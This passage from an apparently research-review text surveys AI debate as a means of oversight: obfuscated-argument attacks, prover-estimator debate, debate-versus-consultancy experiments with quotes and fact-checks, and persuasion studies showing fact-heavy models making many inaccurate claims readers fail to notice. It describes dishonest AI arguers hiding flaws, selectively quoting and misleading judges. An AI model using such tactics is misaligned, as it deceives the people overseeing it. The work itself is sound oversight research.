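They address this by considering only *robust* arguments, whose conclusions still hold if a small share of the judgements are wrong. Suppose a conclusion holds as long as no more than 10% of its claims are false. If the conclusion fails, more than 10% must be false, so each random check has at least a one in ten chance of selecting a false claim. The chance that 29 checks all miss is at most 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%, whether the argument makes 100 claims or 10,000. The full method also makes the arguer commit to its answers before it learns which ones the judge will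 check, so that it can't adjust them.

Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake can overturn isn't worth much. They suggest creating it through repetition, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That protects against careless mistakes, but not against a source that misleads everyone who reads it.

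When no opponent challenges an argument, a judge can therefore rely on it only if it is short enough to check completely or if its conclusion would still hold despite some errors. A claim limit keeps the argument short enough to check, so it matters more here than in a debate, where a good opponent can find the weak point in an argument of any length.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the opponent to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

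Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number known to be composite although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater can prove that at least one of these claims is false, but identifying which would mean learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long, since the two arguments look so different.

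The general recipe works on ordinary questions. An arguer defending a false conclusion F chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and it is hard to tell which. The arguer then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement for each, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and a judge who checks three at random will miss it 99.7% of the time.

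The honest debater could object that the argument looks contrived, but an expert's sense of this may come from having solved hundreds of similar problems, which is hard to convey to a judge who hasn't. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano give two partial examples, each with about 30 steps even though less than half of the argument is written out. The judge hears one debater say there is probably no flaw and the other say there probably is, and nearly every step she checks is fine in either case.

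Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. The same two conditions apply when nobody argues back, so obfuscation gives a reason to limit claims even in a debate. But they also believe that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. An expert may be right to be 90% confident without being able to write down a short argument that a layperson could check.

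### Proposed repairs

One solution, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to require debaters to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. Under the paper's rules, the judge makes a fixed number of human judgements however long the argument is, and an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem. The drawback is how much the debaters must write out. A model that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

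Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the argument short by changing the opponent's job. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the subclaim she picked, and a human judges the final one. The further off Bob's probability was, the more Alice gains, provided she named the right direction.

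Suppose Alice's argument has one false claim hidden among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and she has little to gain. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name the false claim and would usually have failed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with computing effort comparable to hers. Their proof that an honest Alice wins also assumes that she knows the answers to her own subclaims and that her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ is better. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority would take flaws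 in a quarter of those favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because an error in any one of them would overturn it.

The difference grows with the number of rounds, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal rises roughly as ρ to the power of that number. Three rounds would take about 64 debates in the first case and 1,000 in the second. If Alice cannot find a stable way to make her case, the protocol rejects it, even if it is sound. This may often happen with mathematical proofs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software.

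The guarantee also covers only the average question, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The July 2026 version corrects an error that the definition of stability caused in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The bound on Bob's effort rises steeply with the number of subclaims that Alice may offer at once, and for ten it is about seven million times the bound for three. The theory therefore also needs a limit on claims at each step, although the whole argument can be large, so the proof offers no practical way to weigh the drug example's 30 studies in a single step.

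*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) strengthens one part of the guarantee by giving Bob a fixed procedure that beats a dishonest Alice with overwhelming probability, whatever she does. In the earlier protocol, his winning strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways. However, the paper also proves that the overhead of roughly ρ to the power of the number of rounds is unavoidable for any protocol that can use people's judgements but not information about how they reach them.

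### What a limit cuts out

Much of this theory favours arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, because they can still hold despite a few errors. A claim limit restricts these arguments the most.

Suppose there are ten independent pieces of evidence that a congestion charge would cut traffic, and each multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the odds start even, all ten together raise the probability to 98%, but a model limited to three claims can raise it to only 77%. A judge who sees only those three claims would be right to be unsure, even though the full case is strong. Later sections cover benchmarks that measure how much coverage models lose under such limits.

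Irving and colleagues saw a similar difficulty in debate, where refuting one weak point out of ten shouldn't decide the outcome. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They also suggest that one side could summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces of evidence combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but are unsure about other cases.

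The obvious way to fit a cumulative case under a cap on claims is to summarize it. "Traffic fell in nine of the twelve cities that introduced a charge" is a single claim that replaces nine separate ones. But the judge can't verify it from one quotation, because someone has to go through the list of cities.

A cap alone doesn't determine which claims each side keeps, either. Suppose traffic fell in nine of those cities and rose in three, and each side may make three claims, each about one city. The judge would hear three successes and three failures, just as she would if traffic had fallen in three cities and risen in nine. Every claim would be true and cited, but the limit would have excluded the overall count, which would settle the question.

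A reader who is shown three claims can't assume they are the best ones available. In *Selected Facts*, an economic model of persuasion, a sender who always wants a proposal accepted chooses which facts to reveal to a receiver, who wants to accept it only if it is good enough on average across all its aspects. Even in the equilibrium that is best for the sender, the sender doesn't always reveal the strongest fact in the proposal's favour, so the receiver has to allow that the case for it may be stronger than it looks.

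## Experiments with judges who see quotes and short arguments

The theory describes judges who check claims without error and debaters who play well. Real ones fall short of this, so researchers have staged arguments on questions with known answers and counted how often the judge answers correctly. In most of these experiments, the arguers can read a document that the judge can't, so she knows only what they choose to show her.

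The researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one arguer defends a single answer and nobody replies. In the standard version, the consultant's answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Consultancy tests one-sided quoting because a single advocate chooses all the quotations, even though every one may be genuine.

### One advocate chooses all the quotes

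In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as both arguers and judges. They recruited 19, including 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and were about science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The researchers kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. Because the stories are fiction, judges couldn't rely on what they already knew.

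A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The interface highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. A consultant's limits were twice as high, so the maximum amount of text the judge saw per round was the same in debate and consultancy. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 25. They made more mistakes in the consultancies even though they read more quoted text there. In an average round, a consultant wrote 1,004 characters, of which 402 (40%) were new quotation, while the two debaters together wrote 1,319, of which 362 (27%) were new quotation. Over a whole session, judges saw 5.8% of the story from a consultant and 3.5% from a pair of debaters.

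Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote heavily because a judge has no other reason to trust them. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, so it can do without a quotation. They also read the sessions that judges got wrong and found that in 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Overall, dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Consultancy did even worse under the scoring rule, which penalised confident mistakes and extra rounds. On average, judges would have scored higher by reporting even odds at the start and stopping.

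When GPT-4 was the arguer, the difference disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies. This result reflects the weakness of the 2023 GPT-4 as an advocate more than the effect of one-sided quoting. About a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated quotations it had already used, compared with 3% for the human debaters. It was also bad at lying. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). The comparison between people and GPT-4 is also a little imprecise, because the researchers added consultancy and the GPT-4 arguers partway through the project, and the group of participants changed during that time.

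Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question with a stronger advocate. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to convince the judge. Each session had three rounds and 900 words in total, with 150 words per argument for debaters and 300 for consultants.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
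| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Human judges gained 18 points from a lone advocate with verified quotes, even though the advocate was wrong half the time, and another 10 when an opponent was added. Model judges gained only 6 points from the lone advocate and 22 more from the opponent. The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions, so they are good evidence about this kind of question but limited evidence about other kinds.

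### Why better consultants made judges worse

Khan and colleagues could make an advocate more persuasive by choosing from more drafts. As advocates became more persuasive, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let *r* be the share of judges whom a consultant convinces when defending the right answer, and *w* the share when defending the wrong one. Half the consultants are right, so

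judge's accuracy = ½ × *r* + ½ × (1 − *w*) = ½ + ½ × (*r* − *w*)

Accuracy depends only on the gap between *r* and *w*. If a consultant convinces 80% of judges when arguing for right answers and 50% when arguing for wrong ones, accuracy is 65%. Suppose practice raises those rates to 90% and 75%. The consultant is now more persuasive on both sides, but the gap has narrowed from 30 points to 15, and accuracy falls to 57.5%. If the consultant convinces every judge, accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

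The experiment followed this pattern, with consultants improving more at defending wrong answers than right ones. The researchers conjecture that the models' earlier training had already taught them to argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, which left more room to improve at defending the false ones. The human results of Michael and colleagues fit this explanation. Skilled people were better dishonest consultants than GPT-4, and judges were right less often with them (74% against 80%).

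Verified quotes didn't prevent the decline, because the checker tests each quotation but not the choice of quotations. Picking the most persuasive of 16 drafts also means picking the most persuasive set of quotes from the story. A story of several thousand words contains plenty of sentences that seem to support a wrong answer when quoted out of context. Similarly, if a city's transport report has one chapter on faster buses and another on closed shops, the councillor's model can quote the first chapter six times, word for word, and never mention the second.

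A judge can ask for missing evidence, but the consultant chooses the reply. Khan and colleagues traced 74% of the human judges' mistakes in consultancy to a failure to extract the key evidence. When no contrary evidence appears, the judge cannot tell an honest consultant who has none from a dishonest one who is hiding it. Taking the majority verdict of several runs of a model judge on the same transcript slightly lowered its accuracy in consultancies, though it raised accuracy in debates by about 4 points.

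An opponent can quote evidence that a debater leaves out, but even an honest opponent may not find it. Human judges got 12% of the debates wrong. In 67% of those debates, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotes, often leaving out a sentence that would have settled the question. In 26%, the correct answer was difficult to support with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. An error could have more than one cause. Rewarding quotes therefore puts even a correct answer at a disadvantage if its support is spread thinly across a document.

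### Taking the quotes or the prose away

To separate the effects of quotes and arguments, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of both debate and consultancy. In one, the arguers could only quote. In another, they could only write arguments in their own words. In the third, they could do both, as in the main experiment.

Judges did worse with arguments alone than with arguments and quotes, because an advocate for the wrong answer can lie more easily when nothing in the argument has to match the story. They did much better with quotes alone than with both. Any free prose seems to have helped the side with the wrong answer more than the side with the right one. The researchers kept the prose in their main experiments anyway because they thought people would find it unnatural to read an argument as a bare list of quotes.

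This is the most direct evidence that verified quotes improve judgement, and it suggests that a reader should look at the quotations before the sentences that explain them. But the only judge was GPT-4-Turbo, and the questions suited quotation unusually well, since every careful reader had found the correct answer in the text. Human judges seem to have relied on the quotes too. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 13 said they mostly relied on them, but nobody tried taking the quotes away from human judges.

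Another finding suggests that quotes matter mainly because they carry information the judge lacks. The researchers had GPT-4 debate questions from ten standard benchmarks before a GPT-4 judge, so that the arguers and the judge had the same knowledge. Debate did worse than asking one model on nine of the ten. A weaker judge, Claude 2, also gained nothing from GPT-4's arguments. At that time, debate helped when the arguers could show the judge a document that the judge couldn't otherwise see.

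### How much of the effect is length?

To measure model judges' preference for longer arguments, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament over 291 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The more words a debater had, the higher it finished. In earlier tests, revising an argument after criticism had seemed to make it more convincing, but it also made it much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell which change had persuaded the judge.

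The tournament shows that a longer argument beats a shorter one, which is a good reason to give both sides the same word limit. It does not show that a limit makes the judge more accurate. If both debaters write 300 words, the bias toward longer arguments helps them equally, and the judge might be more or less accurate than with 100 words each.

Khan and colleagues tested two argument lengths on human judges in a preliminary experiment with 32 questions. Arguments were 80 to 110 words long in one version and 300 to 350 in the other. Judges' accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in every debate experiment of that series, so length probably made no large difference. Nine of the 16 judges surveyed had said that longer arguments were easier to judge, and six had seen no difference. Length may not sway people as it does the models, at least up to 350 words.

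The number of rounds also limits how much an arguer can say. With model judges, Khan and colleagues found no gain from debates longer than one or two rounds, and the weakest judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became clearly less accurate as the debates went on. In consultancies, by contrast, judges became more accurate with more rounds, perhaps because they asked the consultant more questions and became less inclined to agree with it.

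This complicates the theory's conclusion that limits matter most when the advocate has no opponent. Limiting the advocate's claims makes the argument easier to check, but limiting the whole exchange also stops the judge from asking questions, and without an opponent nobody else will ask them. If the councillor limits her model to five claims, she should still be free to ask it as many questions as she likes.

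### Contested claims, with sources on both sides

Two sides arguing about a story share the same reliable text, but on a contested public question each side can find its own sources, some of which are wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. Fact-checkers had already labelled each claim true or false based on scientific articles. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

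For each claim, the researchers gathered the top 15 Google search results and had GPT-4o, which also wrote the arguments, expand the short extracts into longer passages. The collection included factual sources that backed the true answer and misinformation sources that backed the false one, so an arguer on the false side could cite a real page that supported its claim. The judges couldn't open the sources. The arguing model also labeled its own evidence, and under its instructions, evidence counted as verified if it came with a web address. This is a much weaker test than matching a quotation to a text, and even an exact match would have been to a passage that GPT-4o had partly written.

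Judges gave a verdict before the session and another after three rounds. The table shows how often each was right.

| Judges' earlier views | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Debate improved both groups by about 7 points. The gaps differed because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics somewhat better. Even this contrast is uncertain, because a test of whether judges' earlier views changed the effect of the format was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

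The detailed results suggest that this is because the sceptics trusted the consultant less in general, which protected them when it was wrong. Whether the consultant was right or wrong, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the judge's first verdict, sceptics ended up on its side less often than mainstream judges did. The gap was widest when the consultant was wrong. Among judges who started with the right answer and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong one, 61% of the sceptics were still right afterwards, compared with 40% of the mainstream judges.

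Consultancy, in which judges hear one advocate with citations, also made the judges' confidence less accurate. The researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far stated confidence lies from the truth. A perfect score is 0, and always reporting 50% gives 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy, which is worse than if they had reported 50% every time.

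The order of the experiments and the choice of judges both favour debate in this comparison. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, partly because these judges had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which may explain part of the 10-point overall gap. Their first verdicts were barely better than those in the consultancy phase (63.2% against 61.4%), which suggests that they didn't know much more about the subject, but they may still have read the arguments with more care.

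Rahman and colleagues also tried 184 claims about climate, about four fifths of them true, but only with model judges, so the results don't show how people would judge the same arguments. Consultants arguing for the right answer improved the judges' accuracy, and those arguing for the wrong one sharply reduced it. Accuracy was steadier with debate, although GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on whether the correct debater spoke first.

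### A judge with only a few checks

None of these judges could look anything up, as the councillor can if she has time. In 2026 a researcher posted an experiment on a forum, without peer review, in which a model judge could make a small number of fact-checks. Claude Opus 4.6 invented three continents, wrote a page of history and politics for each, and wrote 106 questions about them, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, read the relevant page and debated each question for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or a smaller one with 8 billion parameters, hadn't read the page, but it could ask another copy of the large model whether the page supported a particular assertion. That copy would answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

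The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Fact-checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8-billion judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for twenty checks, which comes from 39. Two checks raised the larger judge's number of wrong verdicts from about 6 to about 30.

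The researcher looked at the debates that a judge got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes of these new mistakes. One was faulty checks on honest claims. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text stated that it had paid and didn't mention any dispute. The checking model should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no", which weakened the honest debater's case. Errors like this accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

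The other cause was that the judge picked a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and concluded that this debater had the better argument. This explained about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes. The councillor would make the same error if she used one of her few checks to confirm that London began charging drivers in 2003, and then became more confident in the case for a charge.

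In an invented example, 95% of an honest debater's claims are true, and 80% of a dishonest debater's are. A judge who thinks a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest checks one claim. If it is true, the chance that the debater is honest rises only from 50% to 54%, because dishonest debaters also say mostly true things. If it is false, the chance that the debater is dishonest rises from 50% to 80%. A refutation should therefore count for far more than a confirmation, if the check is reliable. If the checker wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, the chance of dishonesty after a "false" result is only 66%. The 8-billion-parameter judge's typical error was to give a confirmation too much weight, and the 70-billion-parameter judge's was to rely on a faulty refutation.

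The formula for random checks in the theory section assumes that checks are never wrong. It also considers only whether the judge finds a false claim, not what she concludes from true ones. Neither assumption held in this experiment, and making a few checks gave worse results than making none.

The size of the effect is much less certain. With no checks, the larger judge was already right 98% of the time, so checks could hardly raise its accuracy but could lower it a lot. The smaller judge's results are more informative because it had room to improve and still got worse. Its accuracy rose slightly after one check, but chance could explain that. The apparent recovery with twenty checks is weak evidence. If the true rate of dishonest wins were still 5.3%, as with five checks, 39 debates would contain none about 12% of the time. The researcher also reports no score for a judge who sees the question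 and the two answers but no debate. The right answers may have been easy to recognise, since a model wrote both them and the weaker alternatives.

### One criticism that the judge can test

A judge has to decide which claim to check, and an opponent can help by pointing to one. Also in 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported an experiment on this. The judge saw a full programming or logic problem and a stronger model's complete answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. Unlike in the earlier experiments, nobody had told it to argue for something false. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model also examined the answer, decided for itself whether to agree, and gave its reasons.

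The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge who approves everything can't score well. They also reviewed the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
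|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In the other two, judges checked less for themselves after reading the criticism. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as summarising the criticism like testimony instead of testing it, which they could have done. For debate to help, the critic also had to be better than the judge at telling good answers from bad, and in the two pairings without a gain it was hardly better.

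In one programming task, a good criticism helped the judge find an error. The program had to decide whether a tree of *n* connected points can have subtree sizes that add up to *s*, where a point's subtree is the point itself plus everything below it. The program under review rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*. But the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other points are directly under the top one, so the top point counts *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 points counts 1. Judging alone, the judge worked through the sample inputs, wrote out a table of checks and approved the program. The critic supplied the missing lower bound and an input that broke the program, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which the program fails to reject although the smallest possible total is 5. The judge worked out the bound for itself, traced the input and rejected the answer.

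In another task, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when *n* was 0. This claim was short, easy to test, and enough to settle the verdict. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks with a row for *n* = 0, but in that row it described a special case that the code didn't contain. It then dismissed the criticism with high confidence.

The researchers also cut the debate down to the answer and the critic's opening message, with no replies. In the three pairings where debate helped, this short version did as well as the full debate, and judges reached the same verdict with both versions 94% to 99% of the time. This is encouraging for limiting claims, because one good objection was enough to provide the benefit of debate.

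The 2026 result seems to conflict with the human debates, in which 25% of the judges' mistakes involved stopping after a single round. In those debates, both sides wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, so neither had replied to the other after one round. The critic in the 2026 experiment had already read the answer, so its first message was a reply. A useful debate probably needs at least one argument and one informed reply to it.

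Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. When they simplified the judge's instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing shrank, because the original instructions had understated how well consultancy can work. Policy arguments also often lack the definite right answers that programs and logic puzzles have, and the objections that a judge can test in a few steps.

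### Quotes, limits and opponents taken separately

Of the three, the opponent has the most evidence behind it. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both gave a lone consultant as much text per round as two debaters combined, so debate's advantage didn't come from more words. An opponent can bring evidence that the first arguer left out and expose faults in the first arguer's reasoning, but these experiments can't separate the two effects. In the version with quotes alone, an opponent could only bring evidence, and the judges did very well. In the 2026 experiment on code and logic, the judge already had the whole problem and answer, so the critic could help only by finding faults, and it still helped capable judges. Both effects therefore seem to matter, but no experiment here has compared them on the same questions.

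Only one experiment directly tested verified quotes, and it used one model as the judge. None of the five studies took quotes away from human judges while keeping everything else the same. None of them labeled for judges whether a quotation *supported* the claim beside it.

Most of the evidence on word limits is about which arguer wins. The only comparison of lengths with human judges was small and showed no large effect on accuracy. None of the five studies varied the number of claims. They limited words, quoted characters, rounds or checks, and a 150-word argument could contain four claims or fifteen. These studies therefore don't show whether people judge better when an argument makes five claims than when it makes twenty of the same quality.

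An experiment could measure the effect of each feature by crossing all three: few or many claims, with or without verified quotes, and with or without an opponent, which makes eight conditions. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% accuracy takes about 900 judgements on each side of a comparison. Every judgement counts towards all three comparisons, so the experiment would need about 1,800 in total, or somewhat more because judges and questions would repeat. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements for their study. Testing whether the features strengthen or weaken each other may be more useful, but it would take several times more than 1,800 judgements. For example, when there is no opponent, a claim limit could help the judge by giving her less to check, or hurt her by giving the advocate an excuse to leave things out.

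## Experiments on how readers respond to many claims and to citations

Judges in staged debates know that one answer is wrong and try to find out which. People who talk to a chatbot about immigration or taxes have no such warning, and their question may have no right answer. Researchers who study them usually record their opinions before and after the conversation and count the claims the model made. Others measure how citations affect readers' trust in an answer or their choice between two answers.

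### Claim density and persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

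The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions on how to argue, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the reader's moral values, or to present plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. The instruction to appeal to moral values did worse than that basic instruction.

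GPT-4o listed the fact-checkable claims in every message, 466,769 in total. A version of the same model with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers did the same work by hand on 198 messages. Their claim counts correlated with the software's at 0.87 and their accuracy scores at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. This agreement is good enough for comparing averages, but less so for trusting the score of any single claim. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence about models that make more claims per message.

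Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasive arguments. The correlation was 0.76, but it is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion.

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instruction to use facts did cause the larger shift. It is less clear that the number of claims caused it. A model told to use facts may also change its tone and choose different points, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims alone.

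The most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be the most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims on average and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

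The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded readers. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1, to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison across all the conditions gives better evidence. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones predicted no extra persuasion, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

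The participants in these experiments were chatting, whereas the councillor from earlier sections reads a written case. In the same experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Some of that difference may come from the number of claims, since a 200-word message holds fewer than a conversation of several rounds.

### Capping a model at human length and speed

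Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a claim limit in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of which concerned ten British policy proposals. The models beat even the strongest humans by 4.6 points. Those humans were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

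The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. They brought back 43 of the debaters and coached them for about eight hours with a tool that showed how the AI argued and what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long as a debater takes to type.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Claims per conversation | Points behind the uncapped AI |
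|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Capped AI | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Uncapped AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | – |

The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported effect of coaching, an increase of about 1.6 claims, or 54%. The 6.0 in the first row differs from the 4.6 above because it comes from a separate analysis comparing the debaters with the AI in their own study.

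The cap reduced the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0, give or take about 1.7. Conversations with the capped AI lasted as many rounds as before, so people leaving early didn't cause the drop. Ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much people had learned both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7.

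Asking the models to keep to a length did not work, as Khan and colleagues had also found with their debaters. Some models regularly overshot and others undershot. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day. If *E* is the length they wanted, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the conversations already collected, the new target was

(*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

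If the goal is an average of 51 words and the model has averaged 61 over the first half of the conversations, the target for the second half becomes (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words. This controls the average, but a single message can still run long, so the method suits an experiment better than a reader with a fixed amount of time.

The word cap cut the AI's text from about 1,900 words per conversation to about 350, a drop of 82%. Claims fell by only 68%, so the capped AI made about 3.4 claims per hundred words instead of 1.9. The models seem to have cut the material around their claims more than the claims themselves.

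The experiment can't show that fewer claims made the AI less persuasive, because the cap changed several things at once. It cut words and added a delay, and the researchers didn't set the number of claims. A minute and a half between messages gives people time to think of objections. The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to evaluate the claims and argue back.

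The number of claims alone also doesn't explain the debaters' results well. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 lowered its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, the scale the researchers used, a further cut from 12 to 4.6 should lower it by about 3.6 more. But the coached debaters made roughly 4.6 claims and did as well as the capped AI with 12, so either something else was helping them or each of their claims counted for more.

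The rest of the evidence still suggests that the number of claims is a large part of the explanation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. It predicted persuasion better than word count did when the researchers put both in one model. Once they accounted for claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no clear difference. But 13 group averages are a small sample, and averages hide most of the variation between individual readers.

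Hackenburg and colleagues do not determine why claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader, or readers might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. If readers are looking for the point that matters to them, a limit on claims may remove it, whereas if the length of the list impresses them, a limit removes a misleading cue and they lose little.

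### Whether readers notice false claims

In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75), which suggests that readers did not discount false claims. After each conversation, people rated how far the persuader had "lied or made things up". This rating had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

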